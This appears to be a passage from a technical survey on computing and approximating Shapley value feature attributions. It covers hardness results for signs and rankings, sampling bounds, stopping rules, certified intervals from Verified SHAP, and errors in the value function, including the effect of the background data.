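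Neither supermodularity nor monotonicity is sufficient alone. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove this with games that contain a secret coalition. To build a supermodular game that is not monotone, they start with a game in which every Shapley value is 0 and the value function has a kink at coalitions of size n/2. Because of the kink, they can raise the value of one coalition of that size by 1 without breaking supermodularity. This is equivalent to adding the secret-coalition game to the original, so with 30 features the Shapley values change from 0 to ±4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

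The second game is monotone but not supermodular. It gives the value 1 to every coalition with more than half of the players, and to every coalition with exactly half that doesn't include a fixed player i. All other coalitions have the value 0. Player i joining a coalition then never changes its value, so i has a Shapley value of 0. Lowering the value of one of the half-size coalitions without i from 1 to 0 gives i a positive Shapley value, which is again 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 30 players. In both games, an algorithm has to find one coalition among exponentially many, so no polynomial number of evaluations is enough, whether or not P = NP. For monotone games in general, Γ can be as large as 2.3 billion with 30 players, and the second game attains this maximum.

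A supermodular game that is not monotone becomes monotone if we subtract from each v(S) the individual values v({j}) of the members of S. Sampling then gives a relative guarantee for φᵢ − v({i}), the part of a feature's Shapley value that comes from its interactions with others. This guarantee does not extend to φᵢ itself, because v({i}) may be negative and nearly cancel the interaction part.

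## Correct signs and correct rankings

A rejected loan applicant may only need to know that a past default lowered the model's output and mattered more than income, not that it lowered the output by 0.14. Finding correct signs and rankings is also intractable in the worst case, even though they seem easier to get than values within a small percentage error. Sampling can still determine the signs and rankings that have a clear margin, as long as the method is allowed to return "undecided" for the rest.

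### Positive or zero

The zero test from the previous section also rules out a general sign guarantee for any efficient randomized algorithm, unless NP = RP. In the formula "F or x", the Shapley value of x is positive exactly when F can be false, so deciding whether a value is positive is NP-hard for DNF formulas.

Marzouk and colleagues prove a similar result for baseline values of tree ensembles that classify by majority vote. Their forest resembles the one for DNF formulas, but its extra trees always vote "no". The majority is therefore "yes" only if every clause of a 3-SAT formula is true and an added feature x is 1. With an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, x changes the output only when it joins a coalition that satisfies the formula, so its Shapley value is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. Networks with sigmoid activations only approximate outputs of 0 and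 1, so Marzouk and colleagues test whether the value exceeds a small threshold instead of zero.

In these constructions x never has a negative value, so the proofs leave open whether an algorithm could at least tell positive values from negative ones.

### Positive or negative

A small change to the zero test shows that this is hard as well. Take a DNF formula F over n variables and add three more, z, w₁ and w₂. Let A be the assignment in which every variable except z is 0. The model follows two rules:

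- If z is 1, it outputs 1 everywhere except at A.
- If z is 0, it outputs 1 at A and wherever F is true.

This model is itself a short DNF formula. For the all-ones input under the uniform distribution, the contribution of z to a coalition S is half the difference between the model's average output with z = 1 and with z = 0, given that the features in S are 1.

If F is always true, the two averages differ only because of A. Any known feature rules A out, so z contributes only to the empty coalition, and φ_z = −1/((n + 3) · 2ⁿ⁺³). If F is false on some input, that input extends to four assignments of F's variables and w₁, w₂. Setting z = 1 instead of z = 0 raises the output on at least three of them and lowers it only at A. The contribution to the empty coalition is therefore positive and no other contribution is negative, so φ_z is positive.

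The value is never zero, and its sign depends on whether F is always true. Determining the sign is therefore NP-hard for DNF formulas, and also for the random forests and two-hidden-layer ReLU networks that can represent them. If A sets about half of the variables to 1, the argument also holds for baseline values with an all-zeros reference.

### Which of two features scores higher

Arenas and colleagues study monotone formulas with at most three variables per term, under the uniform distribution. They prove that no efficient randomized algorithm can decide which of two features has the higher Shapley value in every such formula, unless NP = RP (Theorem 16).

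The proof uses an identity for the difference between two Shapley values:

$$\varphi_i-\varphi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The weights add up to 1, so the difference is an average over coalitions that contain neither feature.

Recall the formula θ(G), which is false exactly when the variables set to 1 form a clique in the graph G. Let c(G) be the Shapley value of x in "θ(G) or x", which is a weighted count of cliques. Given two graphs G and H on the same nodes, the proof explains the formula

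$$(\theta(G)\wedge y)\vee(\theta(H)\wedge x)$$

for the input with x = y = 0 and all other variables 1. Once x is known to be 0, only the part with θ(G) can still be true. Once y is known to be 0, only the part with θ(H) can. Substituting this into the identity gives φ_y − φ_x = c(G) − c(H), so an algorithm that ranks x and y also determines which graph has the higher clique count.

The next step uses a series of known graphs as a ruler. Let Gₜ consist of t isolated nodes and a clique of the remaining n − t nodes. Its count has a closed form:

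$$c(G_t)=\frac{1}{(t+1)\,2^{t+1}}+\frac{t\,(n+2)}{n(n+1)\,2^{n+1}}$$

Arenas and colleagues omit part of the second term, which does not affect the argument. With 20 nodes, the values for t = 2, 3 and 4 are about 0.0417, 0.0156 and 0.0063. Suppose G has at least two isolated nodes, which can be added without making the clique problem easier. Then c(G) is at most c(G₂), because adding edges can only create cliques. The procedure compares G with G₃, G₄ and so on until c(G) is larger. Then c(G) lies between two neighbouring values in the sequence, and their midpoint has a relative error below 90%. If c(G) is never larger, it equals the last value. But the proof of Theorem 9 shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a relative error of 90% for c(G) unless NP = RP.

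For the formulas in this example, the exact signs of the Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, even though the rankings are intractable. Changing a variable from 0 to 1 in a monotone formula never lowers the output, so when features are independent, a feature whose value is 1 never has a negative Shapley value, and a feature whose value is 0 never has a positive one. If each feature can take both values, the features with a Shapley value of zero are exactly those that no longer appear after every term that contains all the variables of another term is deleted.

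### Comparing one feature across two models

A company choosing between two consortia might want to know which would give it more influence. In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) model each consortium as a weighted voting game and measure influence by the Shapley value, which political scientists call the Shapley–Shubik index. They prove that deciding which game gives a player the higher index is PP-complete.

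A problem is in PP if some randomized polynomial-time algorithm outputs "yes" with probability above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is "yes". The probability may exceed 1/2 by only an exponentially small amount, so polynomially many repetitions may not make the answer reliable, whereas they would for a problem in BPP. Every problem in NP is also in PP.

In the proof, each game encodes a puzzle, and the player's index equals the puzzle's number of solutions times a known factor. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra pad the puzzles until the factors match. Comparing the two indices then means comparing how many solutions the two puzzles have, which is PP-complete.

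Ranking players within a single weighted voting game is much easier, because a heavier player never has less power than a lighter one, though the two may have equal power. With weights 8, 7 and 2 and a quota of 9, any two players can win together but none can win alone, so all three have the same power.

Comparing two games becomes a question about a single model if the model outputs their difference. A ReLU network can compute each game with two hidden neurons, so four are enough for the difference. With an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, the baseline Shapley value of feature i is its index in the first game minus its index in the second. Deciding whether a baseline Shapley value is positive is therefore PP-hard even for networks with four hidden neurons, if their weights can have many digits.

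### Reporting "undecided"

These results rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answer, but they allow one that sometimes declines to answer. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n estimates are within ε of their true values. An analyst can then apply three-way rules:

| Question | Report | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of feature i | positive | φ̂ᵢ > ε |
| | negative | φ̂ᵢ < −ε |
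| | undecided | otherwise |
| Order of features i and j | i higher | φ̂ᵢ − φ̂ⱼ > 2ε |
| | j higher | φ̂ⱼ − φ̂ᵢ > 2ε |
| | undecided | otherwise |

Two values can be ordered when their ±ε intervals do not overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, all reported signs and orders are correct. Comparing many pairs requires no further correction, because all these statements follow from the same n intervals. The ordering rules also apply to rankings by magnitude, since |φ̂ᵢ| is within ε of |φᵢ| whenever φ̂ᵢ is within ε of φᵢ.

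An estimate can be ε closer to zero than the true value, so the rule is certain to find a sign only if |φᵢ| exceeds 2ε. Likewise, it is certain to find an order only if the gap between the true values exceeds 4ε. Putting these tolerances into the Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling gives

$$m\ge\frac{2r^2}{\varphi_i^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\ \text{ for a sign},\qquad m\ge\frac{8r^2}{(\varphi_i-\varphi_j)^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\ \text{ for an order}$$

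For 20 features, outputs between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of 5%, the required numbers of orderings are:

| Size of the value or gap | Orderings for the sign | Orderings for the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,348 | 21,391 |
| 0.01 | 535,000 | 2.14 million |
| 0.001 | 53.5 million | 214 million |

The number of samples needed grows as one over the squared margin. Estimators with lower variance can reduce this number, but no black-box method can avoid the growth in general. The earlier lower bound based on biased coin tosses also applies to signs if every value not determined by a coin toss is 1/2 instead of 0.

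If only the order of one pair of features, i and j, matters, the identity from the proof of Theorem 16 gives a test that takes fewer evaluations. The analyst draws a coalition size from 0 to n − 2, then a random coalition S of that size containing neither feature, and averages v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the draws. Each draw takes two evaluations. For a gap of 0.01, the test requires about 590,000 evaluations, compared with 43 million for ordering all the features by permutation sampling. The analyst must choose the pair before seeing the estimates.

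*Shapley Context Pruning* ranks about ten sentences at a time using 50 sampled orderings, though it recommends more. If the value function lies between 0 and 1, the paper's error bound at δ = 5% gives ε = 0.49, so two estimates would have to differ by 0.98 to establish their order. Training aims for a gap of 0.15 between useful and irrelevant sentences, and establishing the order across that gap would take about 8,500 orderings. The sampling bound therefore does not guarantee the rankings, though the system's test results suggest they may still be useful.

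More samples cannot resolve an exact tie, so the order of the framework and the applications in the conference classifier, for example, stays undecided however small ε is. The sign of a Shapley value that is exactly zero also stays undecided, even if the feature strongly affects the model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and otherwise 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second feature. For the input (1, 1) under the uniform distribution, the first feature contributes +1/4 if it joins first and −1/4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. After a million orderings, its estimate is typically about 0.00025 away from zero, with a random sign. It is correct to report the sign as undecided, but that does not mean the feature is unimportant,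 since its value alone fixes the output at 1.

### Identifying the top k features

Lenders who reject an application often have to name the main reasons, so finding the right set of features matters more than computing precise values. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) looks for the k features with the highest Shapley values, with a tolerance ε that allows each returned feature's value to be at most ε below the true k-th highest. This tolerance lets the search end even when the k-th and (k + 1)-th features are tied, because either one is acceptable.

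The simplest method samples until every feature's confidence interval is no wider than ε. This draws unnecessary samples for features that are already clearly in or out of the top k. SHAP@k instead splits the features into the k with the highest estimates and the rest. It finds the lowest lower bound in the top group and the highest upper bound in the other, and stops when that upper bound exceeds that lower bound by at most ε. When the sampler can treat features separately, SHAP@k draws new samples only for the two features with these bounds.

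Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on four credit data sets. For applicants whom the model rejected, they looked for the top four reasons, with ε = 0.005 and a nominal failure probability of one in a million. The average numbers of model evaluations were:

| Data set (features) | Sampling, all intervals narrow | Sampling, SHAP@k | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP, SHAP@k |
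|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (61) | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 |
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 |
| HELOC (23) | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 |
| UCI Credit (15) | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 |

The savings are largest on German Credit, which has the most features. The stated failure probability is not fully reliable, because the intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which can be a poor approximation for events as rare as one in a million. The method also does not rank the four reasons.

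### Testing whether a ranking is stable

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests of how much of the order in an existing set of estimates can be trusted. The first test compares the top-ranked feature with every other feature, accounting for the fact that it was selected because its estimate was highest. If the second-ranked feature is the hardest to distinguish from the first, this is equivalent to an ordinary two-sided test of the gap between them. If the first rank passes, the procedure tests the second in the same way, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. Another version tests whether a top-k set is correct, with k fixed in advance. Neither version needs a correction for the number of feature pairs, so they usually verify more ranks than methods that apply one.

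Goldwasser and Hooker ran these tests on neural networks for five data sets, with 30 inputs each and 50 repetitions per input. The error rate never exceeded the permitted level. But many rankings were fragile. On German Credit, with a permitted error rate of 5%, the tests could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

When a comparison fails, the estimates suggest how many samples per feature it would need:

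$$m'=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\varphi_i-\hat\varphi_j}\right)^2(\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2)$$

Here z is 1.96 for a permitted error rate of 5%. If both standard deviations are 0.2, a gap of 0.01 requires about 3,100 samples per feature and a gap of 0.001 requires about 307,000. These estimates are low, because at these sample sizes the expected result falls exactly on the threshold and about half of all tests still fail. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer, for example 10%.

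The tests assume independent, normally distributed estimates with known variances. In the experiments, the most common ranking among the 50 repetitions served as the true ranking. This substitute is least reliable for features that are nearly tied.

### Why repeated checks need a correction

Sampling until the ranking looks settled raises the chance of reporting a false order. Suppose two features are exactly tied, and an analyst tests their difference at the 5% level after every batch of samples, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of reporting a false order is 5% with one check, but about 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. It approaches 100% as the number of checks grows, because random fluctuations eventually push the standardized difference past any fixed threshold.

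SHAP@k has this problem because it checks its stopping condition after every new sample but divides the failure probability only among the features, not among the checks.

Goldwasser and Hooker propose two remedies for this problem. After a failed comparison, StableSHAP discards the samples of both features and draws new ones. Each test is then valid on its own, but errors can still accumulate over several attempts. Five independent tests, each with a 10% error rate, have a 41% chance of at least one error. In their experiments, a cap on the number of samples limited the attempts, and the highest error rate for any input was 10% when the permitted rate was 10%.

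SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit the observed order and its opposite. For two features, the ratio is exp(z²/2)/(2Φ(z)), where z is now the standardized difference and Φ is the normal distribution function, so the test amounts to a fixed, stricter threshold for z. With continued sampling, z would eventually cross that threshold too, even if the features were tied, although Goldwasser and Hooker present the test as valid after any number of checks. The test made few errors within the experiments' sampling budgets, but at a permitted error rate of 10% it failed to verify the order of the top five features on any of the five data sets.

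Allowing the k-th check a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), as with the empirical Bernstein intervals, covers any number of checks. To keep the cost low, the analyst can double the total number of orderings between checks. With permutation sampling, the tolerance at the k-th check is

$$\varepsilon_k=r\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m_k}\ln\frac{2n\,k(k+1)}{\delta}}$$

where mₖ is the number of orderings so far. For 20 features and δ = 5%, the tenth check needs 70% more orderings than a single planned check with the same tolerance, although the sample has by then grown 512-fold. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sign and order reported at any check is correct. The analyst may therefore stop at any check and even choose k after seeing the estimates, for example by cutting the list at its widest gap.

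## Intervals that contain the exact value with certainty

A certified interval has lower and upper bounds that contain the exact Shapley value on every run, whereas a sampling guarantee allows a small probability δ that the error is larger than promised. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes certified intervals for neural networks. Its algorithm uses the network's weights to bound the output for whole groups of coalitions at once, instead of sampling coalitions or listing them all. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep a valid interval.

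### Splitting coalitions into branches

To bound φᵢ, the algorithm starts with a group, or branch, that contains every coalition without feature i. It picks another feature and splits the branch into the coalitions that include this feature and those that don't. It can then split each new branch on another feature.

Suppose that the marginal contribution of i lies between L_B and U_B for every coalition in branch B, and let Λ_B be the total Shapley weight of those coalitions. Every coalition belongs to exactly one branch, so

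$$\sum_B \Lambda_B L_B\ \le\ \varphi_i\ \le\ \sum_B \Lambda_B U_B$$

A branch can contain billions of coalitions, but its weight has a simple formula. If the splits have decided s features and included r of them,

$$\Lambda_B=\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom sr}$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the r included features come before i and the excluded ones come after it. Only the order of these s + 1 features matters, and r!(s − r)! of their (s + 1)! orders meet this condition.

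The conference classifier, written as a network of three ReLU neurons, shows how the interval narrows. For a paper with all four features and an all-zeros reference, the feature fg (follows the guidelines) contributes 0 or 1 to any coalition, so its interval starts at [0, 1].

Splitting on dtr, the theoretical result, gives two branches of weight 1/2. If dtr is known, adding fg always changes the output from 0 to 1, so the contribution is exactly 1. If dtr is excluded, the contribution still lies between 0 and 1. The interval is now [1/2, 1].

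Splitting the undecided branch on nf, the new framework, gives a branch without nf, where the contribution is 0, and a branch with nf, where it could still be 0 or 1. The branch with nf has r = 1 and s = 2, so its weight is 1/6 and the interval shrinks to [1/2, 2/3]. Splitting that branch on na gives the exact value, 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. The calculation uses four branches to cover eight coalitions.

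### Bounding the output on a branch

The bounds L_B and U_B come from bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification, where researchers prove statements about a network's output over whole regions of inputs. A mask m represents a coalition, with 1 for each known feature and 0 for the others, and the network runs on mx + (1 − m)z, where z is the reference input. On a branch, m is 1 for included features and 0 for excluded ones, and the algorithm lets it take any value between 0 and 1 for undecided ones.

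Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the branch that includes dtr, with fg known, the neuron t₁ = ReLU(fg + dtr − 1) equals 1, and t₂ = ReLU(fg + nf + na − 2) lies between 0 and 1. The output 1 − ReLU(1 − t₁ − t₂) is therefore exactly 1. Without fg, both neurons and the output are 0. This proves that fg's contribution is 1 for all four coalitions in the branch.

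Interval propagation does not account for the dependence between quantities computed from the same input. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x by −1 and 1. Linear bound propagation avoids this by expressing the bounds as linear functions of the inputs, but it takes more computation per branch. Boetius and colleagues compared these methods on one input of a sonar data set with 60 features. After 400 seconds, the half-width of the widest interval was 29% of the model's output with interval propagation and 1.1% with CROWN-IBP, a fast linear method used in their main experiments. It was 1.4% with α-CROWN, which is more precise but completed fewer splits in that time.

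For interventional values, the algorithm bounds the output for each background point and averages the bounds. It first splits the branches with the largest product of weight and width, since they add most to the remaining gap between the bounds.

### Why the interval closes, and why it can take exponentially long

Each split fixes whether one more feature is in the coalition, so after at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 splits every branch contains a single coalition. The bounds on each branch then equal that coalition's exact contribution, and the interval shrinks to the exact Shapley value. In exact arithmetic, splitting therefore eventually determines the sign of every Shapley value and the ranking of the features, including zeros and ties, which sampling never resolves.

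In a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. Linear bound propagation finds this constant, so the algorithm finishes before the first split. In other models, the contribution has to be constant within every branch before the algorithm can finish, because the bounds consist of only a lowest and a highest value. Boetius and colleagues argue that it is enough for the contribution to be linear within every branch, which a few splits might achieve in a ReLU network. In the example, however, the contribution in the branch with nf and without dtr equals the mask of na, which is linear but ranges from 0 to 1, so the branch needs another split.

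The version in the experiments bounds all n Shapley values together. It splits the set of all coalitions and bounds v instead of the contributions, which avoids repeating work for each feature. However, it does not finish immediately on linear models. If f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), then v ranges from 0 to 2 before the first split. Each feature's interval is therefore [−2, 2], although both Shapley values are 1.

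Even with perfect bounds on every branch, the algorithm would take exponential time in the worst case. Consider a network that outputs 1 if an odd number of its 60 yes-or-no features are 1, and 0 otherwise. With an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, a feature contributes +1 to coalitions of even size and −1 to those of odd size. Every branch with an undecided feature contains both kinds, so its tightest bounds are −1 and +1. To reduce the half-width to 0.01, the algorithm would have to isolate more than 90% of the 2⁵⁹ coalitions. Random sampling needs about 74,000 contributions to estimate one feature's value to within 0.01, with a 5% probability of failure.

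### Experiments on small networks

Boetius and colleagues explained a convolutional network's score for the digit 4 on an MNIST image of a handwritten 2. They divided the image into 64 patches and used a baseline of zeros. The attribution pattern was recognizable after 25 seconds, and the algorithm reached the exact values after 34 seconds on one GPU.

There are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions of 64 patches, but the algorithm needed at most 2.1 million splits because the value function was constant across many coalitions. The zero baseline presumably helped a lot, because replacing a black patch with zeros changes nothing. Listing every combination of 21 patches would take about as many splits, so this case was much easier than one that requires going through all 2⁶⁴ coalitions.

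On tabular data, they computed interventional values with 100 background points for ten inputs per data set, with a limit of ten minutes each. The table gives median times. ExactSHAP is the SHAP library's method for evaluating every coalition.

| Data set (features) | Neurons in hidden layers | ExactSHAP | Half-width at most 10% of output | Half-width at most 1% of output | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
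| Obesity (16) | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German Credit (20) | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom (22) | 8 | out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default (23) | 64, 64, 64 | out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto (25) | 32, 32 | out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel (27) | 8, 8 | out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 32, 32 | out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
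| Annealing (38) | 32, 32 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar (60) | 32, 32 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

Verified SHAP computed exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions and useful intervals for up to 2⁶⁰. ExactSHAP ran out of memory rather than time, which makes the comparison between them less clear-cut. Full enumeration for the Mushroom network takes about 420 million runs of a network with eight hidden neurons, and a program could do these in smaller batches to use less memory.

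The algorithm could not compute tight bounds on three other data sets: Hepatitis C (28 features), Lung Cancer (56) and Online News (58). The Lung Cancer network has only two hidden layers of four neurons, so neither the number of features nor the size of the network determines whether the method works. The width of the first interval is a better predictor. Across the tabular networks, its logarithm had a correlation of 0.956 with the logarithm of the number of branches needed for a half-width of 10%, so a user can recognize early when the algorithm will not produce tight bounds.

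The percentages are fractions of the model's output, not of each Shapley value, so stopping at 10% gives an additive guarantee. If the 60 sonar features shared the whole output equally, each Shapley value would be 1.7% of the output, and intervals of ±10% could fail to determine the sign of any of them. Even the intervals of ±1.1% reached after 400 seconds might not determine the signs, because an interval 2.2% wide can contain both 1.7% and zero.

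### Estimators compared with the exact values

Boetius and colleagues used exact values for the Mushroom, Default and Auto networks to measure the errors of KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and TreeMSR, the tree version of regression adjustment. None of these methods matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP, even when they used the largest sample that fitted in the GPU's memory.

The estimators are much faster, though. On the Auto network, one run of KernelSHAP took about 3.5 seconds (351 seconds for 100 runs), while computing the exact values took 316 seconds. Boetius and colleagues count all 100 runs on the grounds that a single run gives no indication of its own error. But an error estimate doesn't require that many runs, since Mayer and Wüthrich's formula gives approximate standard errors from one.

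In a separate test with the average input as the baseline, Leverage SHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP, as in earlier benchmarks on smaller problems. TreeMSR's performance varied widely between data sets. It did not have the advantage on these neural networks that it had on the random forests in Witter and colleagues' benchmark.

### How large the networks are

Boetius and colleagues trained Mushroom networks with one hidden layer of between 1 and 32,768 neurons. The time to reach exact values grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. However, most of these networks classify the data perfectly, so they probably compute similar functions. A larger network that computes a more complicated function may need many more splits as well as more time per split.

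The largest network in the experiments classifies traffic signs and has about 18 million parameters, going by its listed layers. Boetius and colleagues grouped the pixels of each image into patches and ran the algorithm for up to two hours. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over 10,000 times as many, and their prompts can contain thousands of tokens.

Progress in verification would help, because tighter bounds would reduce the number of splits and bounds that are faster to compute would make each split quicker. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting, and that its software can handle transformers, the architecture of language models. They still describe neural network verification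 as "an open problem". Verified SHAP is also more demanding than an ordinary verification task, because its bounds must be tight enough to add up over all the branches.

### Certified bounds for other kinds of model

*Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2023) computes certified intervals for the Banzhaf values of facts in a database. The Banzhaf value gives all coalitions equal weight. The paper's algorithm, AdaBan, writes the query result as a DNF formula over the facts and bounds the number of combinations that satisfy it. It gets a lower bound by keeping only terms that share no facts with one another, and an upper bound by deleting repeat occurrences until each fact appears once. For example, 11 of the 16 combinations satisfy "x and y, or x and z, or u", and the bounds are 10 and 13. If the interval is too wide, AdaBan splits the formula into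 simpler parts and repeats the calculation.

AdaBan guarantees a maximum relative error, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. If the bounds on a Banzhaf value are 90 and 110, for example, an estimate of 99 is within 10% of every number between them. On TPC-H, a standard benchmark, with a limit of one hour per query result, AdaBan achieved a relative error of 10% on every result for 75% of the queries. Exact computation finished for 58%. A companion algorithm, IchiBan, ranks facts by narrowing their intervals until they no longer overlap or have shrunk to the same value. Certifying the top three or five facts in TPC-H took longer than computing all the exact values, probably because many facts were tied.

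*Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute exact Shapley values of facts over 100 times faster than the previous best method. The speedup comes from treating interchangeable facts as one and computing the values of all facts in a single backward pass.

For nearest-neighbour models, Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, value training points instead of input features. The model predicts a weighted average over the K nearest points, so its squared error involves dividing by A², where A is the total weight of those points. This total changes with every coalition, which had made exact computation expensive. Lyu and Peng use the identity

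$$\frac1{A^2}=\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-tA}\,dt$$

For a fixed t, the factor e^(−tA) is a product with one term per neighbour, so the algorithm can add up the contributions of all coalitions without listing them. It then approximates the integral by a weighted sum over a set of points. The number of points is chosen in advance to keep the error in every value within ε. With five neighbours and 100,000 training points, this took 8.5 seconds per query.

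Lyu and Peng's exact algorithm, which rounds the weights to a few levels, takes about as long. When permutation sampling was given the same time, the agreement between its rankings and the exact ones fell from 0.93 with 150 training points to 0.34 with 100,000, where 1 means identical order. Sampling was still just as good at finding corrupted training data, so a wrong ranking does not always matter in practice.

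The proof for the fast algorithm assumes exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, its error stayed within the tolerance in all 72,000 test runs. However, the only version with a proven bound on rounding errors takes time quadratic in the number of training points.

*QuadraSHAP* applies a similar idea to feature attributions when v(S) is a product of one factor uⱼ for each known feature, or a weighted sum of such products. Survival models and decision trees are examples. For a single product,

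$$\varphi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt$$

The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so a weighted sum of its values at ⌈n/2⌉ points gives the integral exactly. With two features and factors 3 and 2, a single point at t = 1/2 gives Shapley values of 3 and 2, which add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 6 − 1 = 5. Fewer points can be enough if some error is allowed, and the algorithm calculates a sufficient number before it starts. For a survival model with 396,065 features, exact values took about five minutes per explanation, and values within 10⁻⁶ took 0.36 seconds. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors or the error from averaging over a background sample instead of the whole population.

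## Errors in the value function that sampling bounds leave out

Every guarantee so far, including a certified interval, applies to the value function that the program evaluates, which may differ from the one the user intends. The program may average over 100 background rows instead of the whole population, fill in missing features from an inaccurate model of their distribution, or run a faster model in place of the original. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) similarly separates three sources of error: learning a model from finite data, sampling the missing feature values, and sampling coalitions. Drawing more coalitions reduces only the error from sampling coalitions.

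### The 2η inequality

Let v be the intended value function and ṽ the computed one, and suppose they differ by at most η on every coalition. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values, so it is wrong by at most 2η. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so the same limit applies:

$$|\varphi_i(\tilde v)-\varphi_i(v)|\le\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(|\tilde v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{i\})|+|\tilde v(S)-v(S)|\Bigr)\le 2\eta$$

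If sampling brings an estimate within ε of φᵢ(ṽ), the estimate is within ε + 2η of φᵢ(v). *Shapley Context Pruning* states its error bound for a learned value function in this form. With 20 features and η = 0.02, 134,000 orderings reduce the sampling error to 0.01 and guarantee a total error of at most 0.05. A hundred times as many orderings reduce this bound only to 0.041.

The inequality is tight. If ṽ is too high by η on every coalition that contains feature i and too low by η on all others, φᵢ is too high by exactly 2η. But errors can cancel, and an error that is the same for every coalition has no effect on φᵢ.

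Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, give a sharper version for errors that vary with coalition size. If the error on coalitions of size s is at most g(s), then

$$|\varphi_i(\tilde v)-\varphi_i(v)|\le\frac1n\Bigl(g(0)+g(n)+2\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}g(s)\Bigr)$$

An error of η at a single size between 1 and n − 1 therefore changes a Shapley value by at most 2η/n.

The rules for reporting signs and orders need wider margins too. An estimate establishes a positive sign only if it exceeds ε + 2η, and the gap between two estimates establishes their order only if it exceeds 2ε + 2η. The second term in the gap's threshold is 2η rather than 4η because φᵢ − φⱼ is an average of differences between two coalition values, and each difference is wrong by at most 2η.

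### How many background rows are enough

An interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values for all possible reference inputs z. With K background rows drawn independently from the population, the program averages K of these baseline values. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as it does to orderings, with K in place of m. For 20 features, outputs between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of 5%, 100 rows guarantee an error of at most 0.37. An error of at most 0.01 requires 134,000 rows. (The 2η inequality is less useful here, because the average output would have to be accurate for all 2²⁰ coalitions at once. With 100 rows, that route gives a bound of 0.59.)

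These are worst-case figures. If a feature's baseline Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the population, 100 rows give a standard error of 0.02. In a linear model, the error for a feature is its weight times the error in its background mean.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) reports that some explainers in the SHAP library select 100 rows at random when the background data set has more than 100. One of these is ExactExplainer, which evaluates every coalition. Its results are exact for the selected rows but can differ from the values for the full data set. Laberge and colleagues prove that the error becomes normally distributed as the number of rows grows, so users can compute approximate confidence intervals.

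When permutation sampling draws a new row from the population for each ordering, its error bound already covers the choice of rows. But if it draws repeatedly from a fixed file of 100 rows, the bound covers only the error in estimating the average over that file, not the difference between that average and the population average.

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), larger background samples gave more stable SHAP values and rankings. The study recommends using as many rows as possible, perhaps the whole training set, after a pilot run with about 100 rows to estimate the computation required. It tested only one data set and one deep-learning model, and it did not determine an optimal size.

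### Deliberately biased background data

Whoever chooses the background rows can also influence the result. Laberge and colleagues describe an audit of a company whose model favours one group over another. The auditor averages the Shapley values of people in the disadvantaged group, with the favoured group as background data. These averages add up to the gap between the groups' average outputs. If the sensitive feature, such as gender, accounts for much of the gap, the company may not deploy the model. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of rows from each group.

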